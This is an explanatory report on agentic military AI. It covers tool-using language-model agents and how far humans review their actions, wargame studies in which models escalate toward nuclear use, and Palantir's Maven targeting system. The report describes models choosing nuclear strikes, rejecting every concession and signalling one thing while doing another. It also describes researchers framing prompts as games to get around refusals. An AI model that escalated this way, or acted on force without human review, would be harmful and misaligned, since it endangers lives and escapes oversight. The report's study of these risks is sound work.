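# Agentic military software and how much human review remains

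## From a model's answer to a military action

In agentic military software, other programs carry out what a language model writes. Armed forces want to use it to manage battles, build target lists, send drones on tasks and respond to cyberattacks. The public record often shows what a military hopes to buy more clearly than what its units use. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) points to the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents in work from campaign planning to strikes, but she concedes that outsiders can't tell how far such uses have got. How much a person still reviews before the software acts depends heavily on what engineers have connected to the model, so this section starts with those connections.

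### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It can, however, produce a structured request that names an operation and its inputs. Separate code reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. A tool is any operation that the code accepts in such a request, such as searching a database, pointing a camera or sending a message.

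A language-model agent is a language model joined to tools, memory and a control loop, so it can take actions as well as write text. A person supplies a goal in ordinary words. The model writes a plan and requests a tool, the code runs the tool, and the model compares the result with the goal. Then it requests another tool or stops. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes this from a workflow, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance and the model only fills in each one. Anthropic's customers use the word "agent" for both, so readers can't tell from the word alone which one a brochure describes. Programmers can cap the number of rounds or make the agent pause for a person at chosen points.

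In an invented case, a radar near a base picks up an unknown vehicle at night, and the agent has a standing goal to identify anything that comes within five kilometres. The model requests the radar track, then a camera, and gets back a blurred image of a pickup with a covered load. It searches the patrol logs, finds a similar pickup from last week, and concludes that the vehicle may be scouting the base. Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance, and a sharper image would have led to different ones.

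If the only remaining tool writes to the duty officer's screen, the model's conclusion stays text, but if one of the remaining tools sends orders to a drone, much the same words in a different form become an order. Permissions are the rules in the surrounding code that determine which requests run at once, which wait for a person and which the code refuses.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander granted it. They illustrate this with an imagined agent that proposes new assignments for military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another pulls away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. For the software these are the same operation with different inputs,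 so a permission to "reassign units" would cover both. A better permission would also depend on the inputs. Richard and colleagues describe checks of this kind, in which a separate program enforces written constraints when the model's output becomes a tool request. They add that evaluations of such checks have so far covered a narrow range of operating conditions.

That moment is also the obvious place for a review step, in which a person can inspect, change or stop what the software proposes before it takes effect.

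### What older automation did differently

Military automation is decades older than language models. The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system has a fixed job, which is to detect and track incoming shells and fire hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator has a very short window to certify the target. Other systems rely on trained detectors, such as a neural network that has learned from labelled images to pick out vehicles in drone video. These detectors can handle messier input than hand-written rules can, but they still look only for things chosen before deployment.

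Davidovic notes that programmers of older command software had to foresee each condition that would raise an alert, such as an object crossing a perimeter or a battery running low. A commander could not tell the software halfway through an operation that she now cared about finding a hostage in one of several trucks. An agent can take that instruction and work out which cameras to consult. Davidovic also imagines two sensors that report 45 and 38 miles an hour for what is probably one vehicle. An older system needs a rule for that pair of sensors, whereas a language model could infer from context that the two readings belong together. She bases this argument on how such models work and reports no trial of it. If the model wrongly combined readings from two vehicles, one of them would be missing from the map.

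The more important difference is what triggers a request for human input. In older systems, the trigger is a fixed threshold. In an agent, Davidovic argues, the model judges whether it has enough evidence and whether to ask, and it has to interpret even an explicit rule about asking. This is true of a rule written in the model's instructions, but not of ordinary code that blocks every strike request until an officer presses a key, and Davidovic herself recommends building in parts that no language model interprets. A vendor's statement that a system "requires human approval" is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether the requirement is an instruction to the model or a block in the code.

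Three military terms describe where an agent is used. Battle management means tracking friendly and hostile forces during a fight and directing who does what. This includes matching sensors to effectors, which are the missiles, armed drones, jammers and other means of producing a military effect. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A course of action is one of the options planners propose for carrying out a military task.

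An agent can matter in any of these without controlling a weapon. One that only sorts sensor data at the start of the kill chain still influences which targets reach the end. In planning, Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subordinate agents and combines their answers into courses of action. Each answer may be sound on its own but assume different positions for the same troops. Staff officers used to discover such conflicts by talking to each other, but in this scenario they no longer have those conversations.

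### In the loop, on the loop

The usual terms for human review come from control engineering. "Human in the loop" means nothing happens until a person approves it, while "human on the loop" means the system acts unless a person monitoring it intervenes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to categories in the Pentagon's policy directive on autonomous weapons. The directive separately requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the directive, an in-the-loop weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so one selection may cover many targets.

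DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should drop the "loop" vocabulary, partly because a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, he gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the distance to the car ahead. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes the same point about the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that calculates its own path to the target. The human is out of the loop if it covers only the choice of path, but in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire.

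DiNapoli also complains that the labels set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. Someone counts as in the loop whether they understand the evidence or just press "fire" whenever a red light comes on.

Agents make the problem worse, because a press release can truthfully use "human-approved" for very different acts. An officer who approves one strike looks at one vehicle in one place. An officer who approves a course of action may be accepting forty tasks at once, and will probably check whether the plan makes sense as a whole rather than whether each task is right. A commander who approves a standing rule accepts a whole class of future events.

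Some writers have proposed finer scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on civilian software, grades agents on five levels by the user's role. At the fourth level, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only over failures, high-risk states and actions that need consent. At the fifth, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a five-level military scale, on which human authority moves from the moment of action back into design and authorisation. These scales are improvements, but each gives a whole system one grade, which can't show that an agent may be free to choose cameras but unable to fire anything.

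DiNapoli's case for abandoning the labels altogether goes a little too far, at least for someone reading a product description, because the labels still indicate what happens if the human doesn't respond. A system with a human in the loop takes no action without an answer, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead.

### Five questions

Silence is one of five things worth knowing about any of these systems. Another is who starts the action. Older decision aids mostly waited for a request or a fixed trigger. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that monitors the status of units across a theatre and proposes reassignments unprompted. The commander can still refuse a proposal, but no longer decides which matters come up for decision.

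The list of tools sets the outer limit on what the model may choose. Within it, the model may select sources, break the goal into smaller goals and reorder them as events change. The choice of which sensor to consult matters as well as the choice of weapon, because it partly determines what everyone else will know.

Davidovic rests most of her case on the question of what the reviewer is shown. She compares the person who approves a strike to a prosecutor who hears from a police officer about the suspect's gun but not about the video that supports his alibi. She argues that the omission, not the prosecutor's signature, explains the wrongful charge. By the same reasoning, a final sign-off on data that an agent selected is "little more than window-dressing".

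But the police officer in her comparison is human, and commanders have always depended on staffs who filter what reaches them. The comparison shows that the filter matters a great deal, but not that reviewing filtered information is always useless. A prosecutor who can demand the whole file can review a case better than one who cannot, and the same is true of a duty officer who can open the raw camera feed and see which sensors the agent never consulted. The duty officer would also need to tell sightings from guesses, which may be difficult. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, for example, a naval agent passes its earlier inferences to the next watch mixed in with real observations.

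A reviewer needs time to open raw feeds. With the Army's anti-mortar gun, physics limits that time. With agents, the limit may come from the volume of proposals. Richard and colleagues observe that the rate at which the software produces proposals determines each officer's load, whatever the size of the staff. If an agent files sixty proposals an hour, a lone officer has at most a minute for each. If the rate doubles, the officer has at most thirty seconds, even though the approval rule hasn't changed.

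The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject, is an ambiguous sign of the damage. It falls when the software gets better, but also when approving becomes routine. Routine approval invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt.

The last question is what happens if nobody answers a request. It can wait, expire, pass to another officer or go ahead. If it goes ahead, the only remaining safeguard is the monitor's ability to stop the action. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, Leins doubts that people on the loop will have that ability once a system is running. This is too sweeping, because the time available to intervene varies. Someone has four minutes to recall a drone that needs that long to reach a vehicle, but no time to stop a burst of gunfire. In simulated crises where a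 language model's choices take effect without review, there is nobody to answer.

### One vehicle, three settings

Return to the pickup outside the base, and keep the model, the sensors and the conclusion ("possible scout") the same throughout.

Suppose first that the agent can only draft a report. It can read sensors and logs and write to the duty officer's screen. If she is away from her desk, the report goes unread, which is dangerous if the pickup is hostile, but the software takes no further action.

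Developers could also add a tool that files strike proposals. If the code sends the order only when the officer approves, and an unanswered proposal expires after three minutes, there is a human in the loop. If an engineer changed the rule so that an unanswered proposal went ahead after three minutes, the officer would be on the loop instead, even though she would see the same screen and the same evidence.

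In the last setting, the agent tasks a drone under a plan the commander approved the previous afternoon. The plan lets the agent send an unarmed drone to inspect any unidentified vehicle within five kilometres, and at 2:40 in the morning it sends one to inspect a pickup the commander has never heard of. The duty officer can see the drone's track and recall it. One could call this in the loop because the commander approved the plan, or on the loop because the officer is watching. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

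| | Drafts a report | Proposes a strike | Tasks a drone under an earlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action? | The officer, if she acts on the report | The agent, by filing a proposal | The agent, by sending the drone |
| What may the model choose? | Which sensors and logs to consult, and what to write | The same, plus which vehicle to propose for a strike | The same sources, plus when and where to send the drone |
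| What is the reviewer shown? | The finished report | The proposal and the evidence the agent attached | The general plan beforehand, then a moving drone on a map |
| How long does the reviewer have? | As long as events allow | Three minutes | Hours for the plan, minutes for this flight |
| What happens if nobody answers? | Nothing | The proposal expires | The drone flies |

A real installation could run all three at once, and they would then affect one another. A strike proposal rests on pictures taken by the drone that flew under the commander's plan. The officer may study that proposal carefully, but nobody reviewed the flight that produced her evidence. A driver who notices a drone overhead at night may well speed up, and the officer watching on her screen could take that as another reason to fire.

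## What simulations with no human reviewer have found

In a crisis simulation without human review, nobody can call off the model's action, as the duty officer could by recalling the drone. The model chooses an action, other software works out the consequences, and the next turn starts from there. Most of these simulations are wargames, in which players take the roles of states and decide what to do each turn. Researchers have used them mainly to study escalation, a move to a more dangerous level of conflict.

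Simulations with no human reviewer have produced four findings, some better supported than others: models are ready to escalate, their answers change when they are asked again, wording and deadlines affect what they do, and different models behave differently. Headlines like that of Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) suggest only the first.

### Eight nations, fourteen days

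*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these studies, though all its models are now obsolete. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations for fourteen turns of one day each. On each turn a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate language model summarised the consequences, and the summary went into every nation's instructions for the next day. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

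The researchers scored each action by severity, from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario that began without a conflict. The paper reports this as a 256% increase, but 26.02 is 256% of 10.15, so the increase is 156%. Every model showed a statistically significant escalation at the start. The evidence for a steady rise after that is weaker. Average scores were higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of those differences were not statistically significant.

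GPT-3.5 ordered about one nuclear strike per simulation, or roughly 0.2% of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 ordered none in any scenario. The raw version of GPT-4 ordered them far more often, in about 7% of its actions, and once gave as its reason "We have it! Let's use it."

The "neutral" scenario wasn't very neutral, since some nations were described as trying to change the world order and others as defending it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge this and call the work a proof of concept. They reply that real military users would also give a model goals and a history. That is fair, but it means their result is about models with clashing goals.

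### Payne's nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more demanding game and used much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

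On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The action came from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, up to complete surrender; a return to the starting positions; eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional steps; and ten nuclear ones. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers that ranked them. Both sides moved at the same time.

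In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the rung for tactical nuclear use or a higher one. In 16, at least one side reached the rung for threatening to destroy cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

The best-known figure from this study, 95%, has caused some confusion. In Payne's results, it is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling and, separately, the share with tactical nuclear use. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) ties the figure to threats. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) does too, but gives it as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, which Payne found in every game. The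 tactical-use figure may also be too high, because it seems to count every action at or above the tactical rung, and two of the higher rungs are threats of a strategic strike.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which hesitation meant "total annihilation". The other two wars were accidents. To imitate miscommunication or technical failure, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and it twice escalated an extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" these wars, but he makes clear in the main text that it didn't.

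The scoring rules are a bigger problem than the footnotes. On each turn, the side that had picked the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules therefore guaranteed that a model that kept making concessions would lose. Threats against cities gained little territory unless either side had already used a nuclear weapon. The models didn't receive the numbers behind the ladder, but they did receive the outcome of each turn and could learn from it. Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four, and these records reflect the rules as well as strategic skill.

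Payne addresses a different objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. For example, one leader's profile called him unpredictable and dramatic, and Gemini wrote of exploiting its "intuitive and dramatic style". Payne replies that models need a recognisable setting to draw on relevant knowledge, that each model played both leaders and behaved consistently across the two roles, and that three models with the same briefing behaved very differently. These are good reasons to doubt that priming explains the differences between the models, but they don't rule out that the setting made all three escalate more.

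The stakes in these games are also invented, so a model's mistakes harm no one. Payne doesn't dispute that the games are artificial. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but he added that models already advise human strategists. Human wargamers play for invented stakes too, so this objection would be much weaker if people had played the same game and held back. Payne's study has no human players for comparison. A later section discusses whether the results carry over to fielded systems.

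### What happens without a reviewer

In both designs, the first choice takes effect and shapes every later turn. If a nation in the 2024 study armed itself on the second day, its neighbours' instructions for the third day reflected the buildup. Military capacity rose over time for every model in every scenario, although the nations could have disarmed. In Payne's game, when a model went far beyond its announced intentions, the "betrayal" could stay in its opponent's memory for ten turns or more.

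The lack of a human reviewer is clearest in the accidents, which occurred in 86% of Payne's games. The other side was never told that these moves were unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing close to the deadline and chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A person reviewing the order before launch might have noticed that it no longer matched the decision.

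The person might also have missed it, or approved the original strikes without much thought. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne ran the same crisis with and without a reviewer, so their results can't show how much escalation a reviewer would have prevented. That depends on how well people check machines, which other researchers have tested directly.

### Readiness to escalate

Other researchers ask a model for a single decision, so that no earlier choice can influence it. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, asked every version five times and collected 380,560 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and could recommend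 no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from a board game between two fictional nations, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Nine rounds had already happened, and the model advised the nuclear power on the tenth and last. A launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent tested nine models and ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times. Five of the nine launched in most runs of every combination, even when their side was already winning comfortably.

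GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's games and in both of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the designs.

| Design | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear rung or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Reached it in all 8 games |
| Touchent, already winning, in English | Launched in all 30 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, multiple choice | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

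One model's rate of nuclear use went from under 2% to 100%, so no single study could measure its general tendency to use nuclear weapons. Touchent deliberately made a launch the winning move to test whether models would hold back anyway, and the prompt added that the leadership expected them to win. Models from 2024 through 2026 have repeatedly shown a readiness to take or threaten escalatory steps, but how often that ends in nuclear use depends very heavily on the simulation's design.

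Listing a nuclear strike among a model's options may encourage escalation by making a strike look normal. Jensen and colleagues checked whether their list was too narrow by adding "none of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and across all topics they proposed 40 alternatives. Most of these were close to what the same model usually chose, often with a condition attached. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful, so the list may have made the answers slightly more forceful. The options listed can't explain why Payne's models never chose any of the eight ways to back down that they were given, though the scoring rules might.

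In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a bitter border dispute and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war until one side received an explicit objective. This suggests that goals may matter more than menus, but League and Dawson ran only a few games and can't separate the possible causes.

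Models may also recognise that they are playing a game. The 2024 study told its models that their actions would have real consequences, but it gave the nations names like Red and Purple, which suggested a game. Touchent told the models that it was a game because several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Touchent defends this approach on the grounds that researchers already test models this way in wargames. But if a model refuses the direct question and launches a strike in the board game, its play can't show what it would do if it treated the deaths as real.

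Few studies compare models with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in the same two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions and no nuclear option. The two groups agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, but the differences varied by model. How aggressive a model was also depended on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or state the team's decision directly. The players in the simulated discussions didn't really interact, and the models couldn't reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds.

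Payne summarises this study as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people. Lamparth and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a wide range of them. That is understandable, but without a baseline nobody can say whether 8% to 22% is a high rate of nuclear threats for scenarios like theirs.

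Explanations for the models' readiness to escalate remain guesses. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models learned from this literature. Payne wonders whether models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also raises the possibility that human restraint has never been tested hard enough.

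### Variation between runs

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) asked five models the same crisis questions repeatedly and measured how much their free-form answers differed in meaning. All five models' answers varied by much more than a change of phrasing would explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and GPT-4 was the least. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident than when it described the crisis in general, perhaps because fewer responses made sense for a specific incident.

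Newer models still give inconsistent answers. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The share was 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but no position attracted many more answers than another in the escalation questions, so the shuffling probably explains little of the disagreement.

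A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Much of DeepSeek's apparent aggression was inconsistency, because 78% of its recommendations for nuclear use came from prompts where it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

Payne's results call for particular caution because he played few if any combinations of models and scenario more than once. An unlucky answer in a multiple-choice test is one data point among five, but in a played crisis it changes the situation everybody faces on the next turn. If he ran the same 21 games again, some of the winners might well change, and possibly some of the wars. Payne concedes that 21 games can reveal major patterns but can't establish all of his findings statistically.

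### Wording and deadlines

Payne reports that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, rarely using nuclear weapons, but won six of eight when there was one. In a contest over minerals that ended on turn 15, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited strike and won.

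But the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. Those with one included a feared first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government, and the instructions for the overthrow scenario ended with the advice that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes in a footnote that he can't fully isolate the effect of time. He argues that the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios. He also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 received the first-strike story without an enforced deadline and held back. Those rounds are better evidence because the story stayed the same, but he describes them only in passing. The deadline effect is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from fourteen games by one model.

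The evidence on wording is stronger, though the effects are hard to predict. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged across models, the share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. They warn against calling this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and the models often cited actual national policies.

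In Touchent's board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its side was already winning and the prompt was in English, but it never launched when the prompt was in Japanese. Touchent then kept the English prompt and told the model to do all its reasoning in a given language. The launch rate was 93% with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese reasoning. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often raised moral concerns that the prompt hadn't mentioned, which may explain the lower rate. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though the prompt was already in English.

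### Differences between models

Models clearly differ, but it is hard to say which is safest because their ranking changes with the subject. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers. GLM-4.7 recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 23% of its answers and ERNIE 4.5 in 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

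The ranking of models also changes with the simulation's design. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 went as far as threatening cities in 64% of its games, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2. In Touchent's board game, GPT-5.2 launched almost every time and the Claude models launched less often. The two studies used different Claude versions, which may explain some of this, since versions can differ a great deal. When neither side was ahead and the prompt was in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing.

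The few results for models released in late 2026 are informal. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when the other side's civilians were American, and struck 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian. The evidence is weak because it comes from a blog post with small samples. Fitoussi didn't find the pattern in Opus 5.5 and found a milder version in Haiku 5.5, so each model has to be tested separately.

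## Palantir's Maven Smart System

In the crisis simulations, a language model's choice took effect at once. In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, people by contrast choose the target and order the strike. Language models were added to Maven late, and most steps from detection to strike don't need one. It is harder to establish how much the people using Maven can check at the speed it allows.

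Two products share the name Maven, which causes some confusion. Both came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The Pentagon worked first with Google, which withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and then with Palantir, which builds software for combining data. The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs the Maven Smart System, which staff use to plan and order strikes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, runs NGA Maven to find objects in images. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, these detections then go to several other platforms.

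### One target from start to finish

Maven uses a computer-vision model trained to recognise objects such as missile launchers in drone video. When the model detects one, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports from Palantir's demonstrations.

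The accuracy of such detectors can depend on conditions such as weather. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers told her they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

An analyst then checks the label. CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for this and that the software makes it "quick and straightforward". The analyst has confirmed only that the object is a missile launcher. A box on a video can't establish whether it is lawful to strike the launcher, or whether the warehouse next to it is still a military building. In the exercises Probasco describes, staff filter the identified objects down to lawful targets and then rank them by priority.

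Next the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Tom's Hardware calls this feature the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. CSIS calls it a "recommendation algorithm" and discusses it separately from the language-model tools, so it probably doesn't use a language model.

At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next step. He began with "Left click, right click," according to a press account reposted as Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026). He said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

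In the version Probasco studied, the software sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval. It also shows users different data and screens according to their role, so what a click sends may depend on who makes it. Neither she nor CSIS describes a setting that lets an unanswered request go ahead, so on that evidence there is a human in the loop.

After the strike, users watch the drone or satellite feeds to see what happened to the launcher, and analysts store their damage assessment in the same system.

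| Step | What the software does | Language model? | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boxes and labels objects in imagery | No | Nothing yet |
| Validation | Shows the label with the imagery | No | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available forces | Probably not | Picks one |
| Order | Carries the request and the order | Not in the demonstrations | Approves the strike |
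| Assessment | Shows live feeds and stores reports | Not in the demonstrations | Judges the damage |
| Analysis before and between these steps | Summarises reports, looks for patterns, drafts courses of action | Yes | Asks questions and decides what to use |

### Where the language models come in

The last row is important because a language model can influence all the other steps without performing any of them. If its summary describes the warehouse as belonging to a missile brigade, the analyst who sees the yellow box already has a reason to believe it.

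CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that describes three language-model tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask for analysis. An officer could, for example, upload a month of reports on the warehouse and ask what has changed there. Maven Agent Studio supplies "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". These come closest to agents in the sense used here, but CSIS's description doesn't list the tools these assistants can use, so it is unclear what they can do.

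Maven Logic lets people without coding skills build, test and release functions that run on a language model. A sergeant could make a function that extracts locations from patrol reports, and the rest of her unit could rely on it. But an officer who later approves a target may not know that one of its coordinates came from a function a colleague built last week, or how carefully the colleague tested it.

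Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, described a more ambitious use to the journalist Katrina Manson. He said language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. A model might report, for example, that launchers visit a particular warehouse every Thursday. Such a pattern is much harder to review than a single detection, since the analyst would have to open weeks of imagery to confirm it.

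Palantir's demonstrations show language models that answer questions, draft plans and make recommendations. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives information and several courses of action, and then uses the same interface to move parts of the plan forward. CSIS notes that this demonstration showed planned capabilities in an invented scenario. NDTV, citing Wired, describes a demonstration in which the software starts the exchange by alerting an analyst to unusual enemy activity. In March 2026 Palantir published two newer examples. In one, objects detected by another company's AI went into Maven, where users could ask agents about them. In the other, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. Such recommendations are only text, but the person reading them can turn them into an order in a few clicks.

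Maven has so far used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, although the Pentagon has ordered Claude's removal in a contract dispute covered in a later section. How much language models have added is unclear. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures but gives no measurements to support them.

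### The war with Iran

The United States used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 air campaign against Iran. CSIS says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It calls this ten times what was possible before, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defense officials count more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's count.

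These figures count targets struck, and planners had prepared at least some of the target lists before the war began, so a thousand strikes in a day doesn't mean that staff found and approved a thousand targets that day. The totals also don't show how many targets the software suggested first or how many of its suggestions staff rejected, so they can't give an override rate.

The Pentagon has disclosed more about the volume of language-model use than about its purpose. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that usage peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) in a day, some 45 times the earlier peak. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. The peak was therefore between 200,000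 and 400,000 tokens per user. Breaking Defense gives 250,000 tokens as the daily limit for a civilian power user. That many officers were unlikely to be typing at that rate, so much of the traffic probably came from software feeding in documents in bulk. The spokesperson said that Maven can summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

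Most of the 100,000 users may have little to do with targeting. The Marine Corps, which has just opened the system to all its commands, now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application. Earlier growth is also hard to trace, because the 20,000 users that many articles give for May 2025 were users of NGA Maven, which people reached through more than 35 tools. That figure came from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of NGA.

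NATO bought a version of Maven for its European military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Germany and France haven't adopted it for their own forces.

### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that 20 people can now do what took 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Probasco made it in August 2024, writing that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of a celebrated cell from that war, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* reports that Palantir executives used the comparison later that year to promote the product's success to investors.

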